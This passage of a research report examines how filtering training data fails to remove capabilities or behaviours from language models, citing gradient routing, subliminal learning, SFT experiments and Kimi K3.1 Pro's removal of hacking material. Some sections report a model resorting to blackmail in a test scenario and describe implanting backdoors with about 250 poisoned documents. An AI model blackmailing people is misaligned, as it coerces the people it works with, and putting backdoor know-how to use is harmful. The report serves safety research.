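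Larger models might learn much more from the same small amount of data that a filter misses. Rathi and Radford warn that this could produce U-shaped scaling, in which filtered models first fall further behind unfiltered ones as size increases, then catch up. A developer who extrapolated from smaller models would then expect the filter to work best at the sizes where it had begun to fail.

Their own results show no sign of such a turn. The larger models trained on more text, which must have included more leaked medical text, yet the compute slowdown still increased. They call for experiments on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

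They also argue that filtering would still be useful if this happened. A model that had to work out medicine from fragments would need to reason at length, which would give a monitoring system more text to check for forbidden requests. This helps only when the developer runs the model and can read its reasoning, so it does not protect open-weight models.

### Confining a subject to removable weights

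Some developers might prefer a training method that tolerates missed labels over a more accurate filter. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) train the model on the subject they want to exclude, but steer what it learns about that subject into a small set of weights, which they then delete. Their method, selective gradient masking, is a variant of gradient routing, which Cloud and others introduced in 2024.

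The method reserves a few units in every layer for the forget domain. The next step depends on the example's label.

| Label | What training does |
|---|---|
| Forget domain | Updates only the reserved weights |
| Retain domain | Switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them |
| Uncertain or none | Updates all the weights in the usual way |

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method has an advantage when forget-domain text is unlabelled. If the reserved weights are already good at the subject when such text appears during training, they help process it and receive most of the update. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring the updates from individual examples, finding that unlabelled forget-domain examples mainly changed the reserved weights, even with no masking.

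They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain and a model of 64 million parameters. In one run, 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on all the English text and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. In effect, 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had reached the remaining part of the network. Filtering by the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data. The share stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent when up to 40 percent of the Spanish had no label. It was smaller in larger models, though the largest was still tiny by current standards.

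Spanish and English are easy to tell apart, so a second test used biology articles in the English Wikipedia, which made up 3.7 percent of the tokens. The researchers added no artificial errors, but articles on other subjects contain some biology. They compared gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. At any given level of general ability, the model trained with gradient masking was worse at biology than both filtered models. It retained more ability in the related subjects than the strictly filtered model did, but training needed 5 to 6 percent more compute to reach the same general ability.

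Further training restored the model's biology capability about as quickly after gradient masking as after filtering. The gradient-masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology to match an unfiltered one, the same as after strict filtering and slightly more than the 85 million after weak filtering. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that Rathi and Radford also tested, needed 13 million. Gradient masking works better than filtering when labels are missed, but it does not much increase the training needed to restore the capability.

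*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for every restricted subject. Text on virology, for example, always updates the virology module but updates the shared weights only some of the time. The developer can switch each module on or off for different users, so one training run replaces the separate filtered runs that each combination of subjects would otherwise need.

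The experiments used models with 800 million parameters, trained on web text, code and scientific papers. The restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. When every document had a label, GRAM and filtering removed these subjects about equally well. When half the labels were missing, the filtered model was as good at the restricted subjects as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training, compared with 60 percent for the GRAM model. Reaching the same ability therefore took about 1.2 times as much compute with filtering as without it, and about 1.7 times as much with GRAM.

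Both slowdowns are far smaller than those Rathi and Radford reported for medicine. One likely reason is that each restricted subject made up only about 0.25 percent of the training text, so even the unfiltered model had learned little that was specific to it. The comparison within the experiment is still informative because both methods had the same missing labels.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Those runs used complete labels, so they do not show whether GRAM's advantage with missing labels persists in larger models. The researchers have not directly tested their explanation for that advantage. Even with complete labels, an ability that a model assembles from permitted parts would presumably be stored in the shared weights, so deleting a module would not affect it.

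### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn an excluded fact from documents that never mention it. The best-known demonstration is *Connecting the Dots* (2024), in which Treutlein and others fine-tuned language models only on the distances between a city with a made-up name and well-known cities. Afterwards the models could identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, without writing out any reasoning. Other models, trained only on pairs of x and f(x), could define f and compute its inverse.

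A single distance places the city on a circle, and three are usually enough to locate it. No training document contained the answer, so a filter that searched for "Paris" near the made-up name would have found nothing to remove. This is a stronger version of the problem with the dated news story in the introduction, because even a careful reader could not have recovered the fact from any one document.

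Recovering a whole excluded subject this way would be harder. The fine-tuning data consisted entirely of clues to one hidden fact, whereas clues in a web corpus would be thinly spread among unrelated text. The models had also already learned a lot about Paris and only had to connect the new name to it. Treutlein and others found this kind of inference unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complex hidden structures.

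In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2025), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts, such as who a person's spouse is and where that spouse was born, and then asked where the person's spouse was born. The models could combine two invented facts when they wrote out the intermediate step, but not when they had to answer immediately. They could sometimes answer immediately if one of the facts was a real one already learned in pre-training. Ramesh and colleagues' transformers had similar trouble combining functions in a single pass.

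A limit may therefore hold when a model answers immediately but fail when it reasons in writing. Current models routinely write out their reasoning, so developers should let a filtered model do the same when they test it.

Inference from context may also affect how a token filter should treat the tokens it finds. Rathi and Radford point out that a model can still form useful representations of medical tokens from seeing them in its input, even if it never trains to predict them. Replacing the tokens with a placeholder makes the text less coherent and prevents the model from forming these representations, which may be one reason why models trained with placeholders took longer to recover their medical ability.

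### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, researchers found that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait, an effect they named subliminal learning. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on the numbers developed the same preference. Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* reproduces the study's abstract, which reports the same effect with computer code and written reasoning, and with a teacher that had been made to behave harmfully.

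Poor filtering does not seem to explain how the student model acquired the teacher's trait. Anthropic reports that neither language models nor researchers who read many examples could reliably find signs of the trait in the data. The effect also disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models, which would be surprising if the numbers contained a hidden reference to owls.

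The researchers prove that the effect must occur under certain conditions, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose that the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and that acquiring the trait moved the teacher's weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student trains to copy the teacher's output, one step of training changes its weights by

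η J<sup>T</sup>Jd

where η is the learning rate. The part of this change that points along d is proportional to |Jd|², which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, the student therefore moves towards the teacher or stays where it is. A student with different starting weights differs from the teacher in countless other ways, so copying the teacher's outputs need not move it in the direction of d.

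This is a problem for developers who train one model on the outputs of another, but it is weaker evidence about capabilities. Most language models can already talk about owls, and the training only makes them favour owls. A commenter on *Subliminal Learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that such training can change how often a model shows behaviours it already has but cannot teach it new ones. According to a reply, some traits, such as seeking wealth, had not transferred at all.

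The study does contain one very small-scale counterexample. A simple network learned to recognize handwritten digits by copying outputs of its teacher that had nothing to do with digits. There too, the two networks had the same starting weights, and the teacher already had the ability. Filtering pre-training text written by people is a different case, because that text doesn't come from a teacher with matching weights. The risk is greater when a developer trains a filtered model on text from an unfiltered model that had the same starting weights.

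### Removing or replacing examples of a behaviour

Filtering also often fails on behaviours that do appear in the data. Developers usually shape how a model responds through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains it on prompts paired with good responses, often written by another model. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that this stage accounts for much of the safety-related behaviour of Google's Gemini models. Deleting the responses that show an unwanted behaviour therefore seems a natural way to try to prevent it.

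Engels and Nanda examined why this works so badly in Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, an informal research update from June 2026. They studied three behaviours of Gemini 3 Flash:

- expressing distress when a user repeatedly says that it is wrong
- doubting that the year is really 2026
- resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario

They took the model as it was before fine-tuning and trained it on 10,000 prompts that the developers of Olmo 3, another language model, had used. Each run used the same prompts but responses from a different teacher model. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model still doubted the date and resorted to blackmail. Both behaviours largely went away with the original Olmo responses or those from the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. Distress decreased with the new prompts whichever teacher was used, so it probably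 has a different cause.

To find the responses that mattered, they next changed the treatment of only some prompts. For doubts about the date, these were the 734 prompts for which either teacher had mentioned a date. For blackmail, they were 540 prompts that had led either teacher to play a role.

| Selected prompts (5 to 7 percent) | All other prompts | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini responses | Olmo responses | Present |
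| Olmo responses | Gemini responses | Absent |
| Dropped | Gemini responses | Still present |

Switching the teacher to Olmo on a small part of the data removed both behaviours, while dropping the same prompts did almost nothing. Dropping them leaves the model without examples of how to respond in such situations, so it can follow milder signs of the behaviour in the remaining responses. Olmo's responses give it examples of a different behaviour. Google DeepMind leaves open whether the model generalizes from the milder examples or infers from all the responses together what sort of assistant it should be.

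Subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation, because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro have different starting weights. The students also did not simply copy their teachers, since they doubted the date less often and used blackmail more often.

When the researchers mixed the two sets of responses at random, doubts about the date increased smoothly with the share from Gemini, while blackmail began rising at a smaller share and rose less regularly. Using Gemini's responses for only 89 prompts, under 1 percent of the total, made blackmail more common. These were mostly prompts unrelated to blackmail that one of the teachers had refused to answer, so a filter for blackmail would not have found them.

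These results don't apply directly to capabilities, because the model could already recognize an opportunity for blackmail and the choice of teacher mainly affected whether it acted on one. After training on Olmo's responses, the model noticed the opportunity only slightly less often, but was the least likely to act on it when it did. Olmo itself almost never noticed the opportunity, so the absence of blackmail in its own responses may reflect a lack of ability.

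The appropriate remedies also differ. A developer can change a behaviour by replacing the unwanted responses with better ones, but deleting the relevant training data is more suitable for withholding knowledge, because a model cannot use facts it has never encountered. When O'Brien and colleagues tried replacement, it seemed to backfire, since their false biology papers often raised the models' test scores.

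### What 250 documents can implant

A backdoor is a hidden response that a model gives only when its prompt contains a certain trigger, such as an odd phrase. Souly and others found in 2025 that about 250 malicious documents were enough to implant one in language models of several sizes, even though the larger models had trained on far more text. Shilov and colleagues infer that larger models need more accurate filters, on the assumption that accidental leakage works the same way.

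If that assumption held, developers would need a better filter each time the corpus grew. In the introduction's example, a filter with 97 percent recall misses 300 of 10,000 forbidden documents. In a corpus ten times as large, it would miss 3,000, and the developer would need 99.7 percent recall to keep the number at 300.

But an implanted trigger is a poor guide to how a model learns a complex skill. An attacker writes the malicious documents to teach one association and can repeat it in each, whereas leaked documents are a haphazard sample of a whole subject. The trigger phrase occurs nowhere else, so ordinary text doesn't teach the model a different response to it, which may be why the number of malicious documents needed hardly depends on the size of the corpus. The model also has to produce only one kind of response to the trigger, while helping someone with a difficult laboratory procedure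 requires getting many different steps right.

One of the filtering experiments supports this distinction. If the 250 documents had 1,000 tokens each, the attack would use 250,000 tokens. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on more than a thousand times as many tokens of carefully chosen biology papers, and the models still fell short of the unfiltered one.

The backdoor result is probably a better guide to isolated facts, such as a single quantity or the name of an ingredient. Like a trigger, such a fact is one association that the rest of the corpus neither teaches nor contradicts. If a model lacks only one such fact to have a dangerous ability, a few hundred leaked copies of that fact could be enough to give it the ability.

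## Evidence from released models

The largest language model in the filtering experiments had 6.9 billion parameters, and many released models are far larger. The best-documented case of filtering in a larger model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched in October 2026 after removing material on cyberattacks from its training data. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues' models, but uses only about 104 billion of them for each token.

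### What Moonshot removed and measured

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, with much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for its successes. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports Moonshot's finding that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily as post-training grew, although nobody had set out to teach it. Moonshot traced the ability to security-related text in the general data for mid-training (a stage between pre-training and post-training) and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

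Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, 2026). It did not try to remove hacking ability altogether, and it argued that open models help organizations find flaws in their own software.

Moonshot measured the effect by comparing the released model with a version built the same way but without the cuts. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса* (Antipov, 2026) describes the company's in-house test, which uses real flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and must take control of the program in an isolated environment. It has three attempts at each task and no strict time limit. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says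 it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports four scores, all measured by Moonshot.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but the model still solved four fifths of the tasks. Antipov points out that this doesn't mean it could break into eight out of ten programs chosen at random, since it was given the vulnerable code and told roughly where to look. Those hints also make the test a poor measure of which facts the model lacks. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when the prompt contained the relevant abstract, and a hint about a flaw may help in a similar way.

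### How much a difference of 9.5 points can prove

The four scores are consistent with a very small test. They equal 19/21, 18/21, 17/21 and 7/21. If each score is the share of tasks solved, a test with fewer than 200 tasks could produce all four only if the number of tasks was a multiple of 21. If there were exactly 21, the cuts reduced the number of tasks the model solved by two.

A difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. Suppose the version without the cuts solved the same 17 tasks as the released model and two more. If the cuts had no effect, either version was equally likely to come out ahead on each of those two tasks, and the version without the cuts would come out ahead on both one time in four. At the same rate, 42 tasks would give a difference of four tasks and a chance of one in 16, and 63 tasks would give a difference of six and a chance of one in 64. The rise from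 K3 to the released K3.1 Pro is at least ten tasks, which is much too large to be explained this way.

A larger test would remove only some of this uncertainty, because Moonshot's comparison appears to rest on one model of each kind. McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT differed by up to 66 points on one test. There is no evidence that K3.1 Pro varies that much from run to run, but the random seed could explain part of a 9.5-point gap between two models. The cuts probably reduced the ability, as one would expect from the controlled experiments, but the size of the reduction is much less certain.

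The scale also compresses differences near the top. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the scores would correspond to per-attempt success rates of about 13 percent for K3, 42 percent for the released model and 54 percent for the version without the cuts. The released model's gain over K3 was 83 percent of the other version's gain on the published scores, and about 70 percent on the per-attempt rates. The second figure is only a rough correction because real tasks differ in difficulty, but on either measure most of the improvement remained without the security material.

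### General skill or an incomplete filter

According to Antipov, Moonshot's explanation is that better programming, debugging and persistence over long tasks make a model better at exploiting flaws, even if nobody trains it to do so. This is plausible because someone who can trace why a program crashes already has many of the skills needed to turn the crash into an attack. The experiments with held-out combinations also showed that networks can often combine parts they know well into an ability they were missing. If Moonshot's explanation is correct, a developer could remove every document about hacking from the training data and still produce a model that is good at hacking by training it to program well.

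A filter that covered only part of training, or that missed relevant material, would also produce these scores. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so cuts made in mid-training and post-training could not remove what K3 had learned about security in pre-training. Rathi and Radford's filter lost most of its effect when it was applied only from partway through training. Moonshot's filter may also have missed material, because security knowledge is scattered through ordinary programming data. For example, someone who reads why a programmer added a length check to a function also learns how to attack the older version.

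One disputed explanation for K3's own low score is its training data. A US official had accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model, meaning training K3 on that model's outputs. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's weakness at hacking, because Anthropic blocks advanced requests for cyberattacks, and its models' outputs would therefore contain few examples. If so, K3's training data was filtered by accident, and the resulting limit disappeared after further training from which Moonshot had deliberately removed security material. That would favour the general-skill reading. But the accusation is unproven, and K3 may instead have had too little reinforcement learning to carry out long tasks.

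The most direct way to separate the two readings is to make the filter stricter in steps and train a model at each step. If the filter was leaky, the hacking score should keep falling while the ordinary coding score stays about the same. If the ability comes from general skill, the hacking score should level off and fall further only when the filter begins to damage coding. This test requires coding scores for every version. The released model, K3.1 Pro, scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, but that score alone does not show how removing the data affected its coding.

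An easier check is to have security experts read a random sample of the data that the filter kept. If they found security material in one document in a thousand, a corpus of a hundred million documents would contain about 100,000 such documents, and leakage would be a plausible explanation. If they found almost none, the explanation would have to be general skill or K3's pre-training. To tell these two apart, a developer could train smaller models from scratch on filtered data. As a control, it could remove the same amount of randomly chosen programming data from another model's training set, since some of the loss in capability may come from training on less data of any kind.

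Moonshot could probably calculate a compute slowdown from results it already has. It saw the ability rise during post-training, so it may know when the version without the cuts passed 81 percent. If that happened after 70 percent of the post-training compute, the slowdown for that stage would be about 1.4, and the cuts would have delayed the ability only by the time needed for that much more training. A slowdown of 10 would mean a much longer delay, even with the same two final scores.

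Even a strict filter would have no clear boundary, because finding a bug to fix it and finding it to exploit it are largely the same work. To get a much lower score, a developer might have to remove practice at debugging, one of the main skills people want from a coding model.

### What outsiders can test

Outside groups can now run K3.1 Pro themselves. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by British and American government institutes, provides an independent baseline for the model's predecessor.

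The institutes used ExploitBench, a public test with 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32 percent, well below the newest leading models but above the 24 percent of GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at such tasks. The score includes credit for intermediate stages. K3 did not reach the final stage, taking control of the program, in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. On Moonshot's own test, which counts only that final stage, K3 succeeded on 33.3 percent of the tasks. The two scores are therefore similar only by coincidence, and the same model can appear incapable or fairly capable depending on the software it attacks and the help it receives.

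In a second test, K3 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its built-in safeguards did not stop it from trying. Repeating both tests on K3.1 Pro would show whether the improvement Moonshot measured carries over to tasks that Moonshot did not choose.

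Such tests would not show the filter's effect unless outsiders also had the version trained without the cuts, and publishing that version would defeat the purpose of filtering. Moonshot could instead host both versions on its own servers and let an evaluator test them there.

Outsiders can measure recovery more easily, by training the released weights on security material and recording how fast the score rises. Antipov notes that nobody yet knows how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed. The difficulty matters less than usual here, because an attacker who downloads the model already has most of the ability, and full recovery would add perhaps two tasks in 21.

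### Judging a release by its neighbours

Moonshot's defence of the release depends on a ranking. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts also moved the model from just above DeepSeek's open model to just below it. If the test has 21 tasks, a single task separates DeepSeek's model from each version. A ranking that close could change with a different set of tasks.

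OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight language models it released in August 2025. Its paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) reports that gpt-oss remained less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, even after further training meant to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The further-trained models did not substantially advance what open-weight models could do, though they may have added slightly to their biological capabilities.

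This comparison is useful for deciding whether to publish a model, because it measures what an adversary would gain over the models already available. It is weak evidence about filtering because it did not include an unfiltered gpt-oss, so the result could reflect the filter, the models' size or the rest of their training. The standard also changes as new models are released. If every developer may release a model that falls just short of the best existing one, the abilities of open models can rise indefinitely without any release breaking the rule.

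### Biological models released without viral data

According to Maiwald and colleagues, developers of biological models have relied on filtering training data more than on other safeguards. They describe two prominent releases: ESM3-open, a protein model trained without a large set of viral proteins, and Evo 2, a DNA model trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes.

The evidence for ESM3-open is the stronger of the two. Its developers found that filtering made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly affected its predictions for other proteins. The controlled study of protein models found the same pattern, so the result is less likely to depend on one model's design.

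Black and others showed in 2025 that further training Evo 2 on the excluded genomes can improve some dual-use abilities, so the limit is at least partly reversible. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the filter. An increase in score from 0.2 to 0.3 after further training would undo the filter's whole effect if an unfiltered model would have scored 0.3, but only a fifth of it if that model would have scored 0.7. Recovery cost, as defined in the introduction, cannot be calculated without the unfiltered model's score.

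### When a filter changes the permitted data

An older release shows that a filter can also change abilities nobody meant to change. Before training the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, OpenAI removed violent and sexual images from its data. It then found that models trained on the filtered images sometimes produced more pictures of men and fewer of women than models trained on the original data. The filter had removed a larger share of the images of women, so women made up a smaller share of the images that remained.

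OpenAI's remedy was reweighting, which makes some of the remaining examples count for more in training. It trained a classifier to tell whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each remaining image x the weight

P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

In an invented example, a dataset has 1,000 images of women and 1,000 of men, and a filter removes 200 images of women and 50 of men. Women now appear in 800 of the 1,750 remaining images, or 46 percent. If the classifier can use only this difference to tell the filtered dataset from the unfiltered one, and is trained on equal numbers of images from each, the formula gives images of women a weight of 1.09 and images of men a weight of 0.92. Each group then counts as 875 images, which restores the original balance.

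Reweighting corrects only differences that the classifier can detect. It can also work against the filter, because it gives the highest weights to the images that most resemble what the filter removed, which would include any explicit images the filter had missed. A developer who reweighted a text corpus in the same way could restore the balance of subjects but also give more weight to each document that leaked through the filter.
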